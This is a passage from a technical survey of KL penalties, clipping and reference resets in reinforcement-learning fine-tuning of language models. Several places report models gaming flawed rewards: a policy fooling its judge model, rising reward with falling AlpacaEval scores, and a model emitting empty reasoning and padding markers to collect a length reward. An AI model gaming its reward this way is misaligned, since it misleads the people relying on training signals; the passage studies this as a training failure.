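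The swapped penalty is better at keeping the probability of old responses from falling close to zero. At β = 0.25, the short answer has a probability of about 6% under the swapped penalty, compared with 0.04% under the ordinary penalty.

The remaining case is k3 in the reward, where the coefficient is k3 itself. Because k3 is never negative, it lowers the reward for a response whether the policy generates it more or less often than the reference model does. If the policy generates a response at a tenth of its reference probability, the correct penalty adds 2.30β to the reward, but k3 subtracts 6.70β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and the policy generates one of them only 5% of the time. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes that 5% even lower.

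Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss corrects the gradient, because each supplies one of the two terms in the product rule. When the policy's probability is ten times the reference model's, the coefficients are 1.40 from the reward and 0.90 from the loss, which sum to 2.30. When it is one tenth, they are 6.70 and −9, which sum to −2.30.

### Effects on later tokens

These derivations treat a whole response as a single choice. Real programs compute the estimates token by token, so even with the right estimator, it matters whether the estimate goes in the reward or the loss. Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin with "Sure" half the time, but the policy always continues with a sentence that the reference model would write only a tenth of the time. With k1 in the reward, "Sure" gets a coefficient of 2.30 because the penalty for the following sentence counts toward it. With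 k2 in the loss at each token, "Sure" gets a coefficient of 0 because its own probability is the same under both models.

Tang and Munos conclude that losses computed this way give at best part of the gradient for the whole response. Using k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are therefore no longer equivalent in token-level code. Weighting each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens recovers the full gradient.

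### Samples from an older policy

Another error appears when the program takes several optimisation steps on one batch. After the first step, the responses come from an older policy, π_old, so averaging over them no longer estimates the expectation under the current policy. The standard correction multiplies each term by the importance weight w = π/π_old. GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but leaves it out of the penalty, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. Their corrected penalty is w · k3.

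The weight does more than adjust for old samples. It depends on the current policy, so the software differentiates it along with k3, and the product rule gives a coefficient of

w · (k3 + 1 − π_ref/π) = w · log(π/π_ref).

The approximation error in GRPO's gradient cancels. This holds even on the first step, when w equals 1, because w still has a nonzero derivative. With a reference penalty, the corrected gradient for the whole objective is

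E_old[w · (r − β log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π],

where E_old is the average over the older policy's responses.

Zhang and co-authors built a family of algorithms called regularised policy gradient (RPG) on this principle. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. After 400 steps, GRPO scored 37.5% and DAPO, a GRPO variant without a reference penalty, scored 54.4%. One version of RPG, which penalises KL divergence in the usual direction, scored 57.1%.

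Those gains can't be attributed to the corrected gradient alone, because RPG also used a wider clipping range than GRPO, adopted DAPO's method of filtering prompts, and periodically replaced its reference with the current policy. A second version of RPG used a different loss that in theory has the same gradient before clipping, yet it scored only 45.4%. Clipping, implementation details, or chance can evidently shift the result by more than ten points.

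### Tests with language models

The most systematic comparison comes from Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They sampled five responses per prompt, used the RLOO baseline and tried penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In the main experiments, every update used fresh responses from the current policy, which ruled out errors from old samples.

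| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped divergence at each token | Stable, with lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every penalty strength except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and at low strengths it performed about the same as with no penalty, as the theory predicts. But when the researchers took four steps on each batch instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every strength.

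k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside its training. For Llama the pattern reversed, with gains of 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. (These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would turn a score of 50 into 59.5.) Correct gradients helped both models, but the results give no general reason to expect the larger benefit on unfamiliar subjects.

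It is not clear why k1 did better. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the swapped divergence lower and k1 in the reward left the policy less random, but they do not think either difference explains the scores. In a shorter experiment at β = 0.1, they also tried using each estimator in the reward and the loss together. Every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and k3 in both did best on the science questions.

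Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others update the policy. This saves time, but the responses come from a policy up to ten updates old. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, both with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, and k1 in the reward again scored higher. Since the reward was an exact check, this is evidence that even a weak penalty can stabilise training when there is no reward model to exploit. The theory does not fully explain the ranking, because with old samples none of the four versions gives exactly the right gradient for whole responses.

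Kezhao Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on mathematics, using GRPO with β = 0.5 and fresh samples for every update. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
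| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

On mathematics, using k1 in the loss gave almost the same results as using no penalty. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did and made the rewards less variable, but it scored slightly lower. At this penalty strength, both k2 and k3 prevented much of what the model could have learned. Liu and colleagues recommend k2 because its gradient is correct and training is steadier, but their benchmark scores do not give further support for choosing it.

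The two studies disagree about whether a correct gradient raises scores. The higher β doesn't obviously explain this, since Shah and colleagues report similar rankings at β values of 0.3 and 1. But they put k1 in the reward, while the other team put k2 in the loss, and the two studies also used different models and baselines.

A small test on diffusion language models fits the same theory. These models fill in text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, and their exact response probabilities are hard to compute. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), k1 in the loss led to collapse, k3 was unstable and k2 was stable. k3 has an additional problem here because it contains a ratio of probabilities, which is computed by exponentiating an approximate log-probability. This magnifies any error in the approximation.

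### Corrections in recent models and software

DeepSeek has since changed its estimator. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's, the same correction Zhang and her co-authors derived. DeepSeek explains that plain k3 gave "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" to tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. For a token with a probability of 0.01% under the policy and 10% under the reference model, the coefficient is −999 with plain k3 but should be −6.9. According to the report, these noisy updates accumulated, lowered the quality of later samples and made training unstable.

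Correcting the gradient was one of several changes made to stabilise training. DeepSeek also stopped training on poor responses that had become too unlikely under the current policy. It reports that even with the corrected gradient, the best penalty strength varies by subject, and mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training specialist models using GRPO, with settings close to those of earlier work, which suggests that the correction remained in use. A single model then learns from the specialists by distillation, writing responses and learning to match the specialists' probabilities on them. The KL divergence is the main objective in this step instead of a small addition to a reward, so an error in its gradient could do more harm. Tang and Munos found that correct gradients made a significant difference when the divergence was large, and give this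 kind of distillation as an example.

Another fix is an option in the training library verl, described in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. This gradient is correct at each token for fresh samples but still somewhat biased for old ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a method that adds up the exact contributions of the most likely tokens at each position and samples only from the rest, which gives the right value and gradient on average for that position. ProRL, a project that periodically resets its reference model, puts k2 in the loss.

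### Comparing a penalty with no penalty

Researchers often train a model with and without the reference penalty and attribute the difference to the penalty. If the program puts k1 in the loss, neither run has a working penalty, and one has more noise. A working penalty of the same strength lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by more than ten points, but the scores of 41.4 and 41.8 from this comparison would seem to show that a penalty makes no difference. If the program puts k3 in the reward, a collapse might look like evidence that penalties destabilise training.

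Results with k3 in the loss are harder to interpret, because this version does restrain the policy. If GRPO performs better without its penalty, that is evidence against using k3 in the loss at the chosen β, but it does not show that k1 in the reward would also hurt performance. The problem does not affect InstructGPT or the 2020 work on summarisation, since both used k1 in the reward.

The mistake can be hard to see in the usual training charts, because k1 and k3 both estimate the divergence correctly on average, even in implementations where their gradients are wrong. A researcher who sees the divergence climbing might reasonably increase β, but with k1 in the loss this would only add noise.

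The same β can also produce penalties of different strengths in two programs. The original GRPO divides the reward advantages, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. This doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty when half the responses are correct, and multiplies it by about eight when 1 in 64 is correct. A fair comparison would therefore tune β separately for each version and compare the runs at equal measured divergence as well as at their best scores.

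Most of these experiments also used exact checks of mathematical answers, which leave little for a policy to exploit. The experiments show that a wrong gradient can destabilise training and lower accuracy, but they do not test whether a correct one reduces reward hacking. Testing that would require training against a learned reward model with each estimator and placement, and measuring quality separately, as Gao and his co-authors did with their gold model.

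## Dropping the penalty and limiting the size of each update

Many recent training recipes leave out the reference penalty, which avoids the problem of estimating it. Most of them still limit how far each update moves the policy, usually with some version of PPO's clipping.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO applies its limit to each token separately. As before, w = π/π_old compares the current policy with the one that wrote the batch, here for a single token, and A is the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

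min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces any w outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token with an advantage of +1, increasing its probability raises the objective until w reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the objective stays at 1.2, so the gradient is zero. If earlier steps on the same batch have lowered w to 0.5, the objective is the minimum of 0.5 and 0.8. That minimum is 0.5, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient increases the token's probability.

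When the advantage is −1, making the token less likely raises the objective until w falls to 0.8. Below 0.8, the objective stays at −0.8, so the gradient is zero. If w has risen to 1.5, the minimum of −1.5 and −1.2 is −1.5, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore blocks only updates that would move a token's probability further from its old value.

Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it is not a hard bound. At the first optimisation step on a batch, every ratio w is 1 (apart from small numerical differences), so clipping does not restrict that step, however large it is. If a token's ratio overshoots the limit, clipping does not push it back. The ratio can even keep moving, because updates for other tokens change the network weights that all tokens share. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM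 RL* that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a well-defined limit on divergence.

### Drift over many updates

Even a hard bound on each update would not bound the total change. When the program samples a new batch, the current policy becomes π_old and every ratio returns to 1. If each update could raise a token's probability by at most 20%, 20 updates could take it from 1% to about 38%, since 1.2²⁰ is about 38. If all other tokens are grouped as one outcome, the KL divergence between successive policies stays below 0.01, but the divergence from the starting policy reaches about 1.1.

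A flawed reward can push a token's probability in the same direction 20 times, which random noise would rarely do. If a reward model overrates a phrase, responses containing it get positive advantages in batch after batch, until nearly every response contains it. A reference penalty would grow as this happened, but clipping wouldn't respond to the accumulated change because each step is small.

### Rare and common tokens

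A limit on the ratio also gives rare tokens much less room to rise than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that with ε = 0.2 a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. In the team's early runs, the policy quickly became less random, and its responses to some prompts were nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room, but kept the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of some tokens to zero. This change, called clip-higher, kept the responses more varied and came with a rise in accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%.

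*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, far outside any normal range, but only about 0.1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81, which PPO allows, even though 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

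They prefer total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It also equals ½ E[|w − 1|], averaged over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO's test checks |w − 1| for only the sampled token, which amounts to estimating this average from a single draw. The estimate is noisiest for rare tokens, which come up often enough to matter. In responses from a 30-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 1% or less.

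To test whether clipping rare tokens slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 10%. The model learned considerably faster. The results only partly support clip-higher, since removing just the upper limit for these tokens kept the policy varied but barely sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit sped up learning at first but then reduced diversity, and removing both limits worked best.

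They also list the tokens that clipping blocks most often and conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning. The lists include "Wait", "Thus", "Since" and many numbers, but also "the" and the comma. The lists aren't adjusted for how common each token is, so they are weaker evidence than the training curves.

### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). Like PPO, it blocks only updates that move away from the old policy, but it tests the divergence instead of the ratio. The simplest version sets a token's gradient to zero if the token's probability has already changed by more than δ and the update would change it further. Qi and colleagues use δ = 0.15 or 0.2. The table shows where the gradient stops under each method.

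| Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Below 0.008% or above 0.012% | Above 15.01% |
| 1% | Below 0.8% or above 1.2% | Above 16% |
| 50% | Below 40% or above 60% | Below 35% or above 65% |
| 99% | Below 79.2% | Below 84% |

At these settings, DPPO is stricter than PPO about lowering the probability of tokens that start above 75%, and looser for tokens below that. The looser limit speeds up learning but also allows faster drift. A token whose probability rose by the maximum each time would go from 1% to 46% in three updates. DPPO may make each update safer, but it does less to limit drift when a flawed reward keeps pushing the policy in one direction.

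To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO nearly reached that, while training with no limit on update size eventually collapsed, even at the very low learning rates normal for language models. The collapse came with a growing mismatch between the probabilities from the software that generates responses and those from the software that computes gradients, which differ slightly even when the weights are identical.

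The mismatch affects how a program should measure change. Many open-source programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and measure change from those. When Qi and colleagues did this in DPPO, training collapsed as well. It stayed stable only when they measured from the generating software's original probabilities.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. For tokens in poor responses, it was enough to block further reductions once a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily punishing high-probability tokens damages what the model has learned, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

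In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME than GRPO with clip-higher. GRPO collapsed in one of the five setups.

The theory behind the method is less reassuring than these results. Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement from an update is at least the estimated improvement minus

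2ξT(T − 1)D²,

where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, T is the maximum response length in tokens and D is the largest total variation at any token. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 tokens and D = 0.15, the subtracted term is about 45,000, although no policy can improve by more than 1. They also prove a bound based on the average change, which is tighter for long responses, but for 1,000 tokens it is uninformative unless the average change per token is below 0.00025. The theory explains why smaller changes are safer, but it guarantees nothing at the settings people use.

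### A gradual limit

DPPO's cut-off is abrupt. A token just inside the limit gets its full gradient, and a token just outside gets none, with nothing to bring it back. Yao and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind DPPO, replace the cut-off with a smooth penalty. Their method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), maximises the average of

w · A − (|A|/2δ) · π_old · (w − 1)².

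Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives π − π_old = δ for a positive advantage and −δ for a negative one, so the best point for each token is exactly at DPPO's limit. The gradient is multiplied by 1 − |π − π_old|/δ when an update moves a token away from its old probability, and by 1 + |π − π_old|/δ when it moves the token back. With δ = 0.15, a token whose probability has risen by 0.05 gets two thirds of its normal upward push. After a rise of 0.15 it gets none, and after a rise of 0.30 it gets a full-strength push back down.

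Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and exact checks of mathematical answers. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six. GRPO was often unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic, which increases the mismatch between the two pieces of software. Training with no limit did well in some settings, sometimes beating methods with a badly chosen limit, but its performance declined in three. The decline was clearest with a 4-billion-parameter model, whose AIME accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

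When they applied the smooth penalty only outside DPPO's limit, the results were about as good, so they credit most of the gain to the push back. This is harder to assess because they give DRPO's threshold in the main runs as 12.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so if 12.5 is the δ in the formula, the gradient would never reverse. The number may be on another scale.

They also tried ordinary KL and total-variation penalties on the distance from the old policy, and both did worse. They attribute this to the penalties' gradients, which they say matter more than the divergence a penalty is named after. This fits the findings on estimators of the reference penalty.

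*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions DPPO's test of direction, which uses the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update will increase the divergence. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and now have 41%, 50% and 9%. Raising the first token further takes probability mainly from the second, which lowers the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. DPPO would block this update because the first token is already above its old probability. The paper replaces the test with one based on the predicted change in divergence. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one framework, and finds that results depend heavily on both the choice of divergence and the method of estimating it.

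### Which recipes dropped the reference penalty

InstructGPT and the original GRPO combined clipping with a reference penalty, but two papers from March 2025 left the penalty out, for different reasons.

According to *DAPO*, the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The paper's model was trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and took half as many training steps. This result is only weak evidence about the penalty, because the paper attributes the improvement over plain GRPO, which scored 30%, to five other changes.

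Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a reward model's scores can be trusted, and that it isn't needed when a rule checks the answers, because the rule works equally well on any response. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation. This is a good argument about reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out that the penalty also steadies training in other ways. The paper doesn't test this, since it sets β to zero throughout.

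Later reports treat omitting the penalty as normal. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, calls it common practice and cites DAPO, Dr. GRPO and the Chinese model GLM-4.5. It reports that removing the penalty allows freer updates and caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics questions, reports dropping the reference model because it and the policy would not both fit in the memory of two H100 processors.

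Several of the newest open recipes for agents, models that use tools over many turns, also drop the penalty. In a 2026 lecture for the RLHF Book, Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

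These recipes have replaced the penalty with tighter limits on how far the model drifts from the policy that generated the responses. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. On long tasks, the policy also often changes while its responses are still being generated. GLM-5 and Kimi both block the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have moved too far from those used during generation. Yao and colleagues list two other Kimi models, k1.5 and k2.5, as using mirror descent, which discourages large moves with a penalty instead of a cut-off.

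*DeepSeek-V3.2* is an exception because it keeps the penalty. It also reports that performance on mathematics can improve with little or no penalty. This is consistent with the other reports, because most of the published evidence for dropping the penalty comes from mathematics.

Some teams that used verifiable rewards found that they needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which trained models to answer questions about spatial layout, training collapsed easily without it. A β of only 0.0001 prevented this. It is surprising that so small a penalty had any effect, since a response that the policy writes 20,000 times as often as the reference model would lose only about 0.001 points of reward. The penalty may have mattered because when every response in a group earns the same reward, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the penalty supplies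 the only gradient.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code, with a reward based on whether the code compiled and passed its tests. When they used PPO without a penalty, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the divergence from the starting model jumped. With a fixed penalty, training stayed stable but the reward levelled off early.

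A penalty does not always rescue a failing run, though. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its validation score was about to fall. When training continued with a penalty for moving away from this best checkpoint, performance was stable but further improvement was held back. Penalizing movement away from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

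### Learned rewards without a reference penalty

The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker when the reward comes from a learned model. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares its responses with another system's. After 150 steps, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4% to 77.1% with GRPO and to 80.9% with DPPO.

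They report results from step 150 because later versions did worse. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO's average reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, but its AlpacaEval score fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. Limiting the size of each update did not prevent this. It may even have happened sooner because DPPO raises reward faster than GRPO, whose reward had reached only 45.2 by step 450.

Ma and colleagues also trained a model on dialogue with a learned reward. Without a penalty, it collapsed in much the same way as the coding model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. They show a run without the penalty in which the policy learned to fool its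 judge.

Rule-based checks can also have loopholes, particularly when they reward more than the final answer. In the visual-spatial project, some responses followed the required format but left the reasoning section empty. The researchers added a reward for length, and the model then produced extra formatting markers, which increased the reward without adding any reasoning.

### Staying close without a penalty

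Policies trained without a reference penalty often stay closer to their starting point than expected. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning favours solutions near the original model because it trains the model on its own responses.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a reference penalty, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-off each method could reach.

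With GRPO, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new tasks but reduced performance on the old benchmarks much more, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The usual penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

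To test the relationship more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% when it was measured in the usual direction and 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. They then built the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour and trained on it with supervised learning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the behaviour a model ends up with rather than the algorithm used to train it.

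Another experiment, on the science questions, tested whether GRPO forgets less because it learns from the model's own responses or because it also learns from wrong answers. A version that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the original model as GRPO did. A method that learned from right and wrong answers written by others forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training. The reduced forgetting therefore came from using the model's own responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and rules out the KL penalty as the explanation. It also finds that supervised training can avoid much of the forgetting if the model writes fresh training responses at every epoch (one pass through the training prompts), but not if those responses all come from the initial model.

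Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and certain conditions on the set of possible policies, this kind of training converges to the policy that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always succeed. Suppose the medium and long answers are correct in the earlier example, where short, medium and long answers have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. The closest policy that always succeeds drops the short answer and keeps the other two in proportion, at about 97% and 3%. Its divergence is 1.2, compared with 4.6 for a policy that always gives the long answer.

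The theorem assumes that any mixture of two possible policies is also possible, which may not hold for a neural network. Real training runs can also depart from the theorem. In the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, most models settled on one of two equally rewarded answers, even with a penalty.

Even the closest policy with a perfect score can be far from the starting model. If a flawed checker accepts only the long answer, that policy must always give the long answer, which puts it at a divergence of 4.6. Learning from the model's own responses may keep it from moving further than the reward requires, but a flawed reward can require a large move in the wrong direction. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not reward hacking, and did not use learned reward models. They don't know why a large divergence on a new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest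 models. They also did not study training on responses from older versions of the policy, which is common in the agent recipes that have dropped the penalty.

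## Moving the reference during training

Limiting each update does not stop a policy from drifting far from the starting model, while a penalty for leaving that model can hold back a policy that needs to change a lot. A compromise is to keep the penalty but move the reference model during training. The simplest method is a reset, in which the program copies the current policy into the reference model every few hundred updates. The measured divergence then drops to zero, so the policy can move further before the penalty builds up again.

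### Elastic Reset and TR-DPO

An early method, described in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights, in which recent versions count most. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then sets the average back to the starting model. The objective contains no penalty. The policy loses some progress at each reset but recovers quickly, because the average retains part of what the policy had learned. On a translation task, a film-review sentiment task and a technical chatbot with 7 billion parameters, the method reached higher reward with less drift. Elastic Reset keeps pulling the policy back towards the original model, whereas later methods let the reference move away from it.

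Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference in DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, DPO computes the margin

m = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

and minimises −log σ(m). This is the reward model's loss with m in place of the difference in scores. The gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and falls to 0.05 once the margin reaches 3.

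DPO often widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses by lowering the probability of both, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which can be worse than either. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this is hard to reverse late in training because the loss has become nearly flat. Resetting the reference returns every margin to zero and makes the loss steep again.

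The TR-DPO method (for "trust region") has two versions. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ updates. The soft version moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every update. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, τ = 512 and α between 0.5 and 0.6 worked well. At α = 0.6 the reference trails the policy by less than one update on average, so almost nothing holds the policy near its starting point.

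TR-DPO still improved the policies. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by 8.4% over ordinary DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it gained 9.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. When dialogue models had diverged equally from the starting model, GPT-4 rated those trained with a moving reference higher on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.

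### Resets in long training runs

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, brought reference resets to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate NVIDIA report on the same technique, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training used GRPO with a loosened clipping range and a reference penalty of only β = 0.0001.

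NVIDIA kept the penalty because its model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. In its view, the argument for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models without fine-tuning. As training went on, however, the penalty could dominate the loss and make the policy's updates ever smaller. The team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy whenever validation scores levelled off or fell. It also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

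The estimator may explain how such a weak penalty could dominate, since the report's formula puts k3 in the loss. If a token is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3's coefficient is about −10,000. Multiplied by β, that is −1, about as large as a typical advantage. Resetting the reference would remove these extreme ratios.

Training took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first run, then rose again after a reset with no change in settings. The new reference may not account for all of the recovery, because the optimiser was reset too. The third run added instruction-following tasks and continued until responses suddenly grew longer. The model had begun to repeat its answers without stopping, so the next two runs penalised unfinished responses. Later runs sampled more responses per prompt, with two further resets,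 and then raised the length limit.

The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole training recipe, so they show that long training with resets can improve a model, but not how much the resets contributed.

### The β/k result

The formula for the optimal policy shows what repeated resets do in theory. With a fixed reference, the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that training reaches this optimum, π₁, and the program then makes π₁ the reference. The next optimum multiplies by exp(r/β) again:

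π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". After k stages the exponent is k · r(y)/β, which is the same as r(y)/(β/k). So k fully solved stages at strength β have the same optimum as a single stage at strength β/k with the original reference.

In the earlier three-answer example, the long answer has the highest reward, and the starting model gives it 1% of the time. One stage at β = 1 raises this to 12%, a second raises it to 59%, and after four stages it reaches 99%. If the long answer's high score is a mistake, average real quality falls from 0.47 after one stage to 0.01 after four. With resets, the number of stages determines where training ends, rather than β, and with enough stages the policy gives only the highest-scoring response.

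### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If the β/k result were the whole explanation, researchers could skip the resets and use a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a proxy reward model on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then used Dr. GRPO to train policies against the proxy, either without resets or with a reset every 200 updates, and tuned β separately for the two setups.

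The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to a reference summary.

| | Supervised model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

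Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for the larger Pythia model, but nothing for the larger Qwen model. In DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction, a much weaker effect than Gorbatovski and colleagues had found on a similar task. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help less in DPO because it doesn't train against a separate reward model with misleading peaks.

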